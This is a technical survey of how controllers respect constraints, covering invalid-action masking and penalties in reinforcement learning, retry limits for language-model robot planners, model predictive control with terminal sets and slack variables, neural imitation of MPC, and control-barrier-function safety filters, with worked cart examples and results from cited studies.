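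Small estimation errors can therefore give a forbidden action the highest estimated value. Suppose a state has one allowed action worth 1 and twelve forbidden actions worth 0.99 each, and every estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The allowed action then has the highest estimate only about 16% of the time. Large errors also fade slowly. If the network overrates a forbidden action at 1.5, that action is the maximum in the formula, so each full update only multiplies its estimate by 0.99. The estimate takes 41 updates to fall below 1.

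Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019) derived this near-tie in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* and built two tasks to test its effect. The first was a grid of rooms with an exit. The agent needed only three movements (turn left, turn right, go forward), but each existed in five versions, and a room's background colour determined which version worked. This meant 12 of the 15 actions were forbidden in any room. Plain DQN reached the exit only 20% of the time. It usually learned the right actions for one room and kept repeating forbidden actions in the others.

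The second task was a text game with three rooms and 46 combinations of a verb and an object, most of which the game rejected at any given moment. DQN solved it in about half of its runs and never found the reward in the others.

Seurin and colleagues added a second term to the loss, which they call the frontier loss. It pushes the estimate for a forbidden action a⁻ below the estimates for all valid actions by a margin m:

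frontier loss = [Q(s, a⁻) − min Q(s, valid) + m]², whenever the bracket is positive.

The experiments used a margin of m = 0.1 for rewards between 0 and 1, and gave the frontier loss half the weight of the ordinary DQN loss. The paper's pseudocode applies the frontier loss less often, only once the estimated value of a forbidden action exceeds the lowest estimate for a valid action by m. Because the agent has no record of which actions are valid in a state it has never seen, a second network learns to predict this from past accepted and refused actions. In both the grid task (five training runs) and the text game (nine), the frontier loss reduced the number of forbidden actions and led to good policies sooner.

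The frontier loss ranks forbidden actions below allowed ones, even where their true values are in the opposite order. In the grid, turning the wrong way and back adds two steps, so a wrong turn is worth about 0.98, less than the 0.99 of a forbidden action. This distortion is harmless as long as the agent uses the estimates only to find the best action. The method also needs a finite list of actions, and Seurin and colleagues call extending it to continuous commands "non-trivial".

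An earlier remedy changes the update. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) starts from the same observation, that the usual Q-value of a poor action describes an agent that takes it once and then acts optimally. The paper's consistent Bellman operator instead assumes that an agent whose state has not changed will repeat the action. For a refused action this gives Q = 0 + γ·Q, whose only solution is zero. The gap between the best action and the forbidden one grows from 0.01 to 1, and the best action remains the best.

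Bellemare and colleagues tested the operator on a simulated bicycle that had to stay upright and reach a goal 1 km away. With values stored on a coarse grid, the ordinary update at first produced policies that circled the goal endlessly, while the modified update soon produced policies that reached it. The operator requires detecting when the state has not changed, which is easy with a table of states but hard with camera images. Bellemare and colleagues therefore derived related operators for neural networks, which improved on DQN across 60 video games.

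Leaving refused actions out of the training data makes a controller more likely to repeat them. *Delay Constrained Buffer-Aided Relay Selection in the Internet of Things* (2020) points out that one network produces the estimates for all actions. Updates for valid actions therefore also change the estimates for invalid ones, and if the agent never trains on the refusals, those estimates can rise without being corrected.

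### Penalties for invalid actions

The obvious way to widen the gap in value between the best action and the forbidden one is to penalize refusals. If each refusal carries a penalty of c, the forbidden action has value −c + γV, where V is the value of the best action, and the gap grows from (1 − γ)·V to c + (1 − γ)·V. With V = 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of only 0.1 raises the gap from 0.01 to 0.11.

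A penalty can also teach the agent to do nothing. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) trained an agent to spread through a simulated computer network. The "connect" action was essential, but it was invalid with most combinations of its parameters. The simulator replaced each invalid action with a random valid one, and the experiment varied the reward that the agent received for it:

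| Reward after an invalid action | Final score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| Whatever the random replacement earned | 283 |
| 0 | 359 |

With the penalty, the agent stopped choosing "connect". In the middle row, an invalid choice could earn as much as a valid one, so the agent had trouble telling them apart.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain how an agent can learn to avoid an action before it reaches a state where the action works. In a dungeon game, "descend" works only on a staircase. Each failed attempt to descend in a corridor lowers the probability of that action. Because the network shares parameters between states, the agent also becomes less likely to descend on staircases it has not yet reached. This happens even without an explicit penalty, because a wasted step is already worse than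 a useful one.

Zabounidis and colleagues prove that, for a network whose last layer is linear, the action's probability the first time it is valid is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the sum of the downward pushes carried over from other states. The proof requires the new state's features to resemble those of states already visited. In the game Craftax, which has 43 actions, the probability of descending when on a staircase started at 0.023, fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. An entropy bonus keeps the probability from falling below a minimum but slows all other learning.

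A direct penalty on repetition causes a different problem if the agent has no memory. *Improving RNA Secondary Structure Design using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tried to stop an agent from going in circles by penalizing states according to how often the agent had visited them. The agent's best designs were only about half as good as those of an agent without the penalty. It trained on single steps drawn from a store of past experience, with no record of earlier visits, so it learned that the state itself was bad instead of learning not to return to it.

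### Action masking

Action masking removes forbidden actions from the choice before the agent makes it, and so avoids both the near-tie and the penalty. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain it with a policy that has four actions, of which the third is invalid:

1. The network outputs one score, called a logit, for each action. Here all four logits are 1.
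2. The mask replaces the logit of the invalid action with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000.
3. The softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum, turns the logits into probabilities. Without the mask each action would have probability 0.25. With it, the three valid actions have 0.33 each and the invalid one has practically zero.
4. The agent samples from these probabilities. If it picks the first action and receives a reward of 1, the gradient with respect to the four logits is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). Without the mask it would be (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25).

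The zero in the last step means training does not change the logit of the masked action in that state. Huang and Ontañón prove that the result is the true policy gradient of the masked policy, so masking introduces no bias. The proof depends on using the masked probabilities in both of the last two steps. They also tried sampling with the mask but computing the gradient without it. The returns were similar or higher, but the policy changed far more between updates, and on the largest map training took more than twice as long to reach the full score.

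Their main experiment compared masks with penalties in a simplified strategy game where the agent had to send a worker to harvest resources. At each step, the agent first selected a map square containing one of its units. Usually only two squares were valid, so a random choice was valid one time in eight on the smallest map and about one time in 290 on the largest. The table gives the average return over four training runs. For penalties, each row shows the result for the best of four penalty sizes (0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1).

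| Map | With mask | Best penalty | Trained with mask, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

With a penalty of 1 on the smallest map, the agent learned to avoid invalid selections but harvested nothing. With no penalty on the largest map, it selected an invalid square in about 198 of the 200 steps of a game, even at the end of training. The noise in its policy did not break this repeat loop, because nearly all the alternatives to one invalid square were other invalid squares.

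### Taking the mask away

The last column of the table shows the drawback of masking. The agent learns to choose among the valid actions but relies on the mask to rule out the invalid ones. On the largest map, an agent trained with a mask chose an invalid square about 150 times per game once the mask was removed, though it still collected far more than the agents trained with penalties.

Zabounidis and colleagues found a much steeper fall. In Craftax, their masked agent scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. In a simple corridor task, the score fell from 1.0 to 0.3 because the agent had never learned when to open a door. Huang and Ontañón's mask covered only the choice of units and targets, so their agents encountered other kinds of invalid action during training, which may explain some of the difference.

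The zero gradient explains why removing the mask does so much damage. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) notes that training lowers the logit of a valid action that turns out badly, but not that of a masked action. A masked action can therefore end up with a higher score than a valid but mediocre one. Shared parameters can make this worse, because when training raises the score of "descend" on staircases, the score may also rise in corridors, where the action is masked and gets no gradient to lower it.

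Zabounidis and colleagues prepared an agent to operate without a mask. While the true mask was still in place, they trained the network to predict which actions are valid, weighting each prediction by how much an error would change the policy. The predictions were 99% accurate, and the agent scored 43.2 in Craftax when it relied on them. An agent trained without any mask reached 43.9, so the predictor did not improve the final score in deployment. Its benefits are steadier training and an explicit list of actions predicted to be valid, which an engineer can inspect and correct. With the true mask available, the extra training task raised the score from 45.6 to 48.8.

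### When a mask cannot be had

A mask requires a finite list of actions and a rule that determines which ones the plant will accept at each step. Continuous commands such as torque have no such list, so designers usually use a safety filter for them instead.

The rule may also depend on more than the current state. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, describes a wheeled robot that must not turn right twice in a row because its motor drive is faulty. At the same spot, a right turn is allowed if the robot arrived by going up and forbidden if it arrived by turning right. A mask computed from position alone will be wrong in one of the two cases. Chen uses a supervisor that tracks the sequence of actions. The robot can still try every action in every place on some visit, so it can learn all the Q-values.

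In other applications the rule exists but takes too long to compute. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of civil engineering, where each action modifies a design and checking whether the result is allowed may take extensive simulation. Designers then usually use penalties instead, which Reboul and colleagues consider a mistake in principle. An agent has to average many samples of the reward because it is noisy, but a single refusal is enough to establish that an action is forbidden, so in their setting there is "no reason to repeat a known violation". An agent that mixes the two signals has to learn this fixed fact slowly, by averaging.

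An agent that records the result of each attempt can learn which actions are valid from few refusals. Suppose an action is valid when a weighted sum of its d known features is positive, and each attempt reveals the exact sum. Each attempt whose features are linearly independent of those already tried adds a new equation for the d unknown weights, so the agent makes at most d mistakes before it can predict the validity of every action. Most real devices report only that they refused an action, so the agent learns less from each attempt.

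In this model a refusal ends the episode, so it also matters where the agent experiments. Reboul and colleagues describe a task in which the agent can test the same set of doors either at the start or after a long, safe corridor that gives a reward at each step. A mistake at the start loses all the episode's rewards, while one at the end loses only the last. An algorithm that always pursues the best outcome still possible tests the doors at the start, because any untested door there might be the ideal one. Their alternative algorithm plans its experiments, so it learns the same facts by testing the doors at the end of the corridor.

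### Retry limits for robots with language-model planners

Many recent robots use a language model to choose high-level actions such as "pick up the cup", which a separate controller carries out. These planners still repeat failed actions, even though their input includes a history of what has happened, which gives them the memory that a fixed feedback law lacks.

*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured this repetition on 870 simulated household tasks. After each action, the planner received images and a message that the action had finished, even when the system had rejected it. This imitates learned robot controllers, which rarely report why they failed. The best of ten models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 42.1% of the tasks, and people completed 95.4%. For every model, about a third of the failed episodes contained at least three identical actions in a row.

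The planners repeated refused actions partly because they received no signal that the action had been refused. When Wei and colleagues gave the planners feedback on whether the last action had achieved its effect, the success rate rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. But repeated calls still occurred in 22% to 26% of the failed episodes, so some planners repeated an action even after receiving feedback that it had failed.

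A software agent can repeat a call even when its history shows the call and its result, but it does so more often when that record is missing. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 300 histories from Qwen3-8B, a small language model that was solving tasks by calling software tools. The model repeated its latest call 3.3% of the time when the history included that call and its result, and 48.8% of the time when they were deleted. Keeping the record helped less over whole tasks. The model repeated at least one call with the same result in 29% of tasks when it had its full history, and in 57% when it had only summaries.

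Designers of robot planners have addressed both causes. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026), each robot skill returns a short text about its outcome, because a language model without this feedback may generate a plausible but wrong explanation for a failure. *Grounding Language Models with Semantic Digital Twins for Robotic Planning* (2025) masks actions whose preconditions do not hold and keeps a list of actions the robot has already tried. In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot without written memory could remain stuck after a failed grasp until time ran out. With the memory, it could record that it had not secured the object, reopen the gripper and try again.

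A mask can also delay a retry. In *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026), the list of valid actions after certain failures contains only "recover" and "stop". After a successful recovery, it contains only the action that failed, so the planner can retry only after recovering. *VAM* (2026), a study of language models that play chess, expresses the mask as a list of permitted moves in the prompt. Choosing any other move brings a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. The penalty is a weaker constraint than setting a forbidden move's probability to zero, and the two become equivalent only as the penalty grows without bound.

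Simple retry limits reduce repetition much more than they raise success. Wei and colleagues tested a rule that forbids the third identical call in a row. On the model Qwen3.8-27B, the share of episodes with repeated calls fell by 17.6 percentage points, but success rose by only about 2 points, because the rule doesn't help the planner choose a better action. A more elaborate controller, which limits both the retries after each failure and the time spent searching each room, raised success by 3.9 points.

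The same limits helped more when Wei and colleagues also gave the planner a memory of the evidence it had seen and a check on the effect of each action. Without the limits, these additions raised success by 5.4 points, but the planner became so cautious that 56% of episodes ran out of steps. Together, the additions and the limits raised success by 18.8 points. *Towards Zero-Knowledge Task Planning via a Language-based Approach* (2026) similarly combines feedback with a limit on retries. Its planner receives a specific error message, for example that an object is out of reach, and can revise its plan a limited number of times.

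Blocking an action outside the planner does not stop the planner from proposing it. Chen, Singh and colleagues tried a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead. In 71% of tasks, their model still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the blocker. They then trained the model on its own loops, teaching it to avoid each repeated call and prefer the first new call that followed. The share of tasks with such proposals fell to 14%. The share with an actual loop fell from 57% to 6%, compared with 15% for a penalty on each repeat. The success rate barely changed for this model, at about 26%, but rose from 38% to 45% for a larger one.

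## Planning with the limits written in

Masks and retry limits apply to a single action when the controller chooses it. But the controller often has to act well before the plant reaches a state limit. For example, a cart moving at 4 m/s has to start braking 4 m before the end stop. Model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead by forecasting the plant's motion and choosing a sequence of actions that keeps it within the limits. It is the main classical method that represents limits explicitly.

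At every step, the controller solves an optimisation problem. Fink (2021), in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*, writes it for a linear plant whose target is the zero state. The controller chooses the actions u_0, …, u_{N−1} that minimise

Σ (x_iᵀQx_i + u_iᵀRu_i) + x_NᵀQ_f x_N, with the sum over i = 0, …, N − 1,

subject to these constraints:

- x_0 is the measured state.
- x_{i+1} = A·x_i + B·u_i (the model).
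- Every u_i respects the action limits.
- Every x_i respects the state limits.
- The last state, x_N, lies in a chosen terminal set.

The horizon is the number of steps, N. The sum is LQR's cost over the first N steps, and the matrix Q_f represents the cost of all later steps. Fink takes Q_f from the same equation that gives the LQR gain, so the controller behaves exactly like LQR whenever no constraint affects the plan.

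The controller sends only the first action, u_0, to the plant. It then discards the rest of the plan, measures the new state and solves the problem again. This receding-horizon step turns a sequence of plans into feedback control.

### A horizon too short to reach the end stop

A plan is feasible if it meets all the constraints. Suppose the cart is moving at 4 m/s, the cost penalizes any departure from that speed, and the horizon is five samples of 0.1 s. There is no terminal set yet. As the cart passes 6 m, the last point from which it could stop in time, the forecast reaches only to 8 m, so the cart keeps coasting. At 8 m, the forecast ends at exactly 10 m, which the limit allows, and the cart coasts for one more sample. At 8.4 m, even full braking would take it to 10.15 m within the horizon, so no feasible plan exists. The cart will hit the end stop at 3.1 m/s or faster.

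Fink demonstrates the failure on a very similar plant, with a position limit of 10, a speed limit of 10, a maximum deceleration of 20 and a five-step horizon. The plant starts at a position of about 7.3, moving at full speed. The solver finds a plan at each of the first five steps, but the last of these plans ends on the edge of the allowed states. At the next step the solver returns an error and the simulation stops.

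A terminal set fixes this by requiring every plan to end in a state from which the cart can still stop. The invariant set from the first section, x + v²/4 ≤ 10, can serve as the cart's terminal set. A coasting plan that starts at 4 m ends at 6 m and 4 m/s, on the edge of this set. Beyond 4 m, every feasible plan includes some braking, and a cart that reaches 6 m at 4 m/s has only one feasible plan, full braking. The terminal set achieves this without lengthening the half-second horizon. Fink's controller also completes its run from the same starting point once it has a terminal set.

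The terminal set gives the controller recursive feasibility, which means that if a feasible plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. The proof builds the next plan from the current one by dropping the action the controller has just sent, keeping the others, and appending an action that keeps the final state inside the terminal set. Such an action exists because the set is invariant. The resulting plan may not be the best one, but it meets every constraint if the plant has moved exactly as the model predicted.

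A longer horizon can have the same effect. At speeds up to 4 m/s, the cart needs a horizon of about 21 samples, one more than it takes to brake. But *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) points out that the necessary length is generally unknown. It also describes a terminal set that is easy to compute, the states in which the plant is at rest. With this set, however, far fewer starting states have a feasible plan. If every half-second plan must end with the cart at rest, a cart that starts from rest can never exceed 0.8 m/s, and its trip to 9.7 m takes at least 12.5 s instead of 4.4 s.

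A terminal set computed for the wrong model may not be invariant for the real plant. In a simulated driving task, *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024) compared a terminal set valid for all the dynamics the vehicle might have with one computed for a single nominal model. The controller never ran out of feasible plans with the first set, but it did six times with the nominal set and three times with no terminal set.

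### When no feasible plan exists

An unexpected push or a sudden change of target can leave even a well-designed MPC without a feasible plan. The optimiser then returns no action, so the designer has to decide in advance what input to send the plant instead.

The most common answer is to soften the state limits with slack variables. The cart's limit becomes x ≤ 10 + s with s ≥ 0, and the objective gains a penalty on s. The optimiser can then always find a plan, because s can be as large as needed. *MPC4RL* (Reinhardt, Baumgärtner et al., 2025) softens the state limits this way but keeps the action limits hard.

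The form of the penalty determines whether the controller exceeds the limit even when it could stay within it. Suppose the cost is (x − 12)² and the limit is x ≤ 10, so the best allowed value is 10.

| Penalty on the excess s | Value that the optimiser chooses |
|---|---|
| 2·s | 11 |
| 4·s, or any larger multiple of s | 10 |
| 4·s² | 10.4 |
| 100·s² | 10.02 |

At the limit, the cost function falls by 4 for each further unit of x. A linear penalty of at least 4 per unit cancels this gain, so the optimiser stays within the limit whenever possible. Engineers call such a penalty exact. A squared penalty is nearly flat for small excesses, so the optimiser always exceeds the limit slightly. In a real MPC the necessary weight varies with the state, so designers choose a large one to be safe. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2025)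 used a linear penalty with a weight of 15,000.

Slack keeps the optimiser running but does not make up for a horizon that is too short. With the cart at 8.4 m and 4 m/s, a softened MPC with a five-sample horizon would brake fully and forecast an excess of 15 cm. That forecast ends after half a second, when the cart would still need another 2.25 m to stop. If the limit is a steel end stop, the cart would hit it.

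The controller can keep the limits hard when the optimiser fails by storing its last feasible plan as a backup and sending the next action from it. *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) extends the stored plan at each step as the recursive feasibility proof does, by appending an action from a simple terminal controller. The backup works only with a terminal set. Without one, the coasting plan from 8 m has no safe continuation.

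Replaying an old plan gives up optimality. Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, measured the loss on four simulated plants: a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle among obstacles and a robot arm. Replaying a plan from a good optimisation performed at most 1.6% worse than MPC on average. The loss rose to between 11% and 71% when the optimisation that produced the plan had penalised effort far too heavily. Replaying also does not account for disturbances that arise after planning, so the safety guarantee again depends on an exact model.

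### Reference governors

A reference governor sits in front of an existing controller and changes only the target it receives. At each step it moves its current target, r, towards the desired one, r_desired:

new r = r + κ·(r_desired − r), with κ between 0 and 1.

The governor picks the largest κ for which the plant and controller would stay within all limits if the new target never changed again. It can check this by simulation or with a precomputed invariant set. If no movement is safe, κ is 0 and the target stays the same. Keeping the old target is always safe when the model is exact, because the governor has already checked that it is safe to hold indefinitely.

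The cart's LQR law, a = (target − x) − √2·v, commands too much acceleration and overshoots past 10 m if it is given the full target of 9.7 m. With the cart at rest at 0 m, a governor gives the law a target of only 2 m, so the first command is 2 m/s². After 0.1 s the cart is at 0.01 m and moving at 0.2 m/s, and the governor can move the target to 2.29 m. Later it holds the target slightly short of 9.7 m until the remaining overshoot would keep the cart below 10 m. The governor doesn't change the LQR law, which is useful when an engineer can't modify the controller or doesn't want to certify it again.

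The cart can only make motions that the existing controller would produce for some sequence of targets, so it may be slower than necessary. A governor can also be combined with MPC. If the terminal set surrounds a distant target, there may be no plan that reaches the set within a short horizon, and the governor makes the problem feasible again by supplying a nearer target. *A Feasibility Governor for Enlarging the Region of Attraction* (2020) and its companion, *Feasibility Governor for Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), tested this on a plant with the same dynamics as the cart. The combination outperformed a governor in front of LQR. MPC alone, with a horizon long enough to need no governor, performed better still, but its optimisation took too long for real-time use.

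### Why plans run along the limits

If the cost function's minimum lies beyond a limit, the best allowed plan usually touches that limit. For example, a heating controller that minimises energy use will hold the room at the lowest permitted temperature, and a cart that has to arrive as soon as possible will brake as late as possible. MPC therefore tends to operate with no margin, so any disturbance towards the limit causes a violation. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes MPC's guarantee as relative to a particular model.

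Small measurement errors can do as much harm as a physical disturbance. Clement and colleagues added noise to the joint measurements of a simulated robot arm reaching into a shelf. Errors of up to a thousandth of a radian, about 0.06 degrees, cut the success rate of exact MPC by 49 percentage points. Episodes ended at the first violation or solver failure, and both are risks when a plan touches a limit. A neural controller in the same study kept its 91% success rate with errors ten times as large.

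Reinhardt and colleagues built an example where the target lies on a limit. The plant has two state variables, the first of which must not fall below 0, and the controller's objective is to bring both to 0. A random disturbance between −0.1 and 0 pushes the first variable down at every step. The MPC's model omits this disturbance, and its other coefficients are also wrong. The controller steers the first variable to its lower bound, and the disturbance repeatedly pushes it below.

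Q-learning then adjusts the MPC's parameters. To estimate an action's Q-value, the algorithm fixes that action as the first in the plan, optimises the rest and uses the resulting cost. After each step it compares this estimate with the observed cost and changes the parameters to reduce the gap. It may change the model's coefficients and constant bias term, and some terms of the cost, but not the limits. Because violations carry a heavy penalty, they dominate the early costs. After about 20 episodes of 100 steps, the controller had learned to stay a little above the bound.

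The violations stopped once the learned bias was slightly larger in size than the average disturbance. The worst disturbance is twice the average, so the bias alone would not have provided enough margin. The changes to the cost, which also moved the plant's resting point away from the bound, presumably supplied the rest. The controller learned its margin from violations, and that margin is not guaranteed to cover disturbances larger than those it encountered.

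### Margins by design

Robust MPC builds the margin in before operation. The designer assumes that the forecast can be wrong by at most w after one step, and that one step of the plant can enlarge an existing difference between two states by at most a factor L. After n steps the forecast can then be wrong by

w·(1 + L + L² + … + L^{n−1}).

The optimiser tightens the state limits by this amount at step n of the plan, so the real plant stays within the original limits if the forecast stays within the tightened ones. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) use this scheme in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. With a suitable terminal set, the scheme preserves recursive feasibility for every disturbance within the assumed bound.

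The margin can grow quickly with the horizon. For a one-step error of 1 cm:

| Step of the plan | Margin for L = 1 | Margin for L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 cm | 6 cm |
| 20 | 20 cm | 57 cm |
| 40 | 40 cm | 443 cm |

On a 10 m track, a margin of 4.4 m would rule out most useful plans. The margin is this large because the formula includes no correction of the error before the plan ends. Hose and colleagues add a stabilizing feedback law to the forecast, which shrinks deviations as they arise, so the margin levels off.

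A designed margin covers the worst case from the first day, but it reduces the plant's performance even if the worst case never occurs. The learned margin in the MPC4RL example fits the disturbances that occurred, but the controller violated limits during training. Where a single violation is unacceptable, the designer has to start with a robust margin and do any learning in simulation or within limits that are already tight enough.

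### Neural networks that imitate MPC

Solving an optimisation at every step can take too long. In the quadcopter simulation by Hose and colleagues, the solver took more than a second, but the controller had to act every 0.1 s. A neural network can learn to produce the same actions in a fraction of a millisecond. In the simplest approach, behaviour cloning, a computer solves the MPC problem for many states in advance, and the network learns to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and those solutions.

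Unlike the MPC it copies, the network does not check any constraints when it acts. According to *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025), the network generally lacks the MPC's explicit guarantees, and feedback can amplify its errors. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action may be worse.

Milios and colleagues identified an error that more data does not remove. When a robot heads straight for an obstacle, passing on the left and passing on the right may be equally good. The solver returns one or the other depending on how it starts its search, so the training data contain both. A network trained to minimise squared error learns their average, which leads straight into the obstacle.

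The correction has two stages. First, one network learns the total cost that the MPC expects from each state, including penalties for violations. The MPC uses slack variables, so it can compute this cost even for states inside the obstacle. A second network, the policy, then learns to choose actions that minimize the immediate cost plus the predicted cost of the next state. An average of left and right has a high total cost, so the policy chooses one side.

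Milios and colleagues tested both copies on a simulated robot that moved at constant speed and had to steer around a circular obstacle. The table shows how many of the 50,000 states in 500 test runs lay inside the obstacle. The online optimiser in the last row uses the same predicted costs but searches for the best action at every step.

| Controller | States inside the obstacle | Average cost of violations | Time per action |
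|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 861 | 3.4 | 0.004 ms |
| Corrected imitation | 108 | 0.09 | 0.004 ms |
| Online optimiser | 185 | 0.02 | 2.5 ms |

The correction removed seven-eighths of the violating states without slowing the controller. The online optimiser entered the obstacle more often than the corrected copy but less deeply, as its lower cost shows. Some runs started so close to the obstacle that no controller could have avoided it, so even a perfect copy would have had some violating states.

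Other copies have performed well on familiar tasks. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) reports a 98% success rate over 35,000 test runs. In a comparison over 40 impacts, the copy and the exact MPC both kept the hammer within its limits, while a conventional speed controller repeatedly exceeded them. The copy also stayed within the limits when it ran on the physical tool.

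Unfamiliar conditions are much harder. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, trained copies of an MPC for a simulated nuclear reactor that has to follow changing power demands. The copies had to keep the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core within a limit. The tests included only demands that the MPC itself could follow within that limit. On demands like those in training, the copies stayed within the limit for the whole run in 94% to 97% of the 48-hour runs. When the demand could reverse at short notice, which never happened in training, this fell to between 10% and 26%. It fell even though the training had included a round in which the MPC supplied the correct actions for states the copy had reached, a standard remedy for accumulating errors. Doubling the width of the network did not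 improve the result on familiar demands.

Training data can also have less obvious gaps. Clement and colleagues sampled training states for their robot arm with all joints at rest. Two networks that imitated MPC from these states never reached the target, because they had no examples of what to do once the arm was moving. Networks that learned from the model and the cost, without any MPC solutions, succeeded in 76% to 91% of the tests.

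### Restoring the guarantee

One remedy is to check the copy's plan before using it. In the method of Hose and colleagues, the network outputs a sequence of actions instead of a single one. The controller simulates the sequence and accepts it if it meets all constraints and scores at least as well as the backup plan on the control objective. Otherwise it uses the backup. Running the network and the check takes about 0.2 ms on the quadcopter.

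The unchecked network kept the quadcopter within its limits in 84.8% of the runs. In one of the other runs, its plans were feasible for the first 0.6 s, and the quadcopter crashed into a wall 0.3 s later. With the check, all runs were safe, and the controller used the backup in 8% of the steps. In Clement and colleagues' tests on four plants, the unchecked networks violated a limit in 0.6% to 7% of episodes, and the checked ones never did. In both studies the simulated plant matched the model, as the guarantee requires.

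Beja-Battais and colleagues checked each plan in a similar way but called the full MPC whenever the copy's plan failed. This raised the share of reactor runs within the limit to at least 99.8% on familiar demands and about 98.5% on unfamiliar ones. The controller needed the MPC in only 1.6% of steps on familiar demands and 3.1% on unfamiliar ones. The remaining violations are consistent with the lack of a terminal set, which was too hard to compute for this reactor. Without one, a plan could pass the check and still lead to a state from which no feasible plan exists.

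Alsmeier and colleagues avoid the online check by treating the copy's error as a disturbance. If the network's acceleration command for the cart may be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s², the imitated MPC must plan with at most 1.9 m/s² and tighten the position limit as well. The MPC's guarantee then also holds for the copy, provided that the copy's error stays below 0.1 m/s² in every relevant state. Alsmeier and colleagues derive how densely the training states must cover the state space to ensure this, given bounds on how fast the MPC's and the network's actions can change between neighbouring states. They demonstrate the method on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables.

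The amount of training data needed grows steeply with the number of state variables. Hose and colleagues trained on 9.6 million MPC solutions for the quadcopter, about as many as a grid with only five values for each of its ten state variables. The network produced a feasible plan in 72% of new test states. For plants of this size, checking each plan is currently more practical than proving that the network is accurate everywhere.

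The check can also be built into the network. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) adds a final layer that replaces the network's output with the nearest action that keeps the plant in an invariant set. Extra terms in the training loss push the output towards the safe range, so the final layer has less to correct. The MPC that supplies the training data should include the same safety constraint. Otherwise the network learns to imitate actions that the final layer will replace.

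## Safety filters and getting stuck at the boundary

The final layer in that last design is a safety filter, which passes safe commands unchanged and corrects unsafe ones. The nominal controller, whose commands the filter checks, can be a PID loop, an LQR law or a neural network. This kind of filter checks only the current state and command and, unlike MPC, does not plan ahead. This makes it fast, but it can also leave the plant stuck at the edge of the safe set before it reaches the goal.

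### Control barrier functions

The filter needs a test for whether a command is safe. The usual test relies on a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, consider plants whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)·u, where u is the action. They call h a control barrier function if every safe state has some action that satisfies

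dh/dt = ∇h·(f + g·u) ≥ −α(h).

The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γ·h with a constant γ. Then h is allowed to fall quickly deep inside the safe set, only slowly near the boundary, and not at all on the boundary.

The filter chooses the action closest to the nominal command k(x) that passes the test:

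minimise |u − k(x)|² subject to ∇h·(f + g·u) + α(h) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic program, meaning it has a squared objective and linear constraints. With a single constraint, it has an explicit solution. Let η = ∇h·(f + g·k) + α(h), the margin by which the nominal command satisfies or violates the constraint.

- If η ≥ 0, the filter sends u = k.
- If η < 0, it sends u = k + |η|·gᵀ∇h / |gᵀ∇h|².

The vector gᵀ∇h gives the effect of each action component on h. The correction is therefore in the direction that raises h most effectively, and is only large enough to bring the margin up to zero.

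### The filter on the cart

For the cart, the inequality from the first section supplies the barrier function: h = 10 − x − v²/4 while the cart moves towards the end stop. Its rate of change is −v·(1 + a/2), so the condition becomes an upper bound on the acceleration:

a ≤ −2 + 2γh/v.

At 4 m/s, the bound depends on position and on γ as follows.

| Position | h | Largest allowed acceleration, γ = 1 per second | Same, γ = 10 per second |
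|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 4 | 0 | 2 (no restriction) |
| 4 m | 2 | −1 m/s² | 2 (no restriction) |
| 5.8 m | 0.2 | −1.9 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 6 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

With γ = 1, a coasting cart starts to brake gently just after 2 m, while with γ = 10 it coasts until 5.6 m and then brakes hard. Full braking passes the test in every safe state, so the quadratic program always has a solution within the actuator's range.

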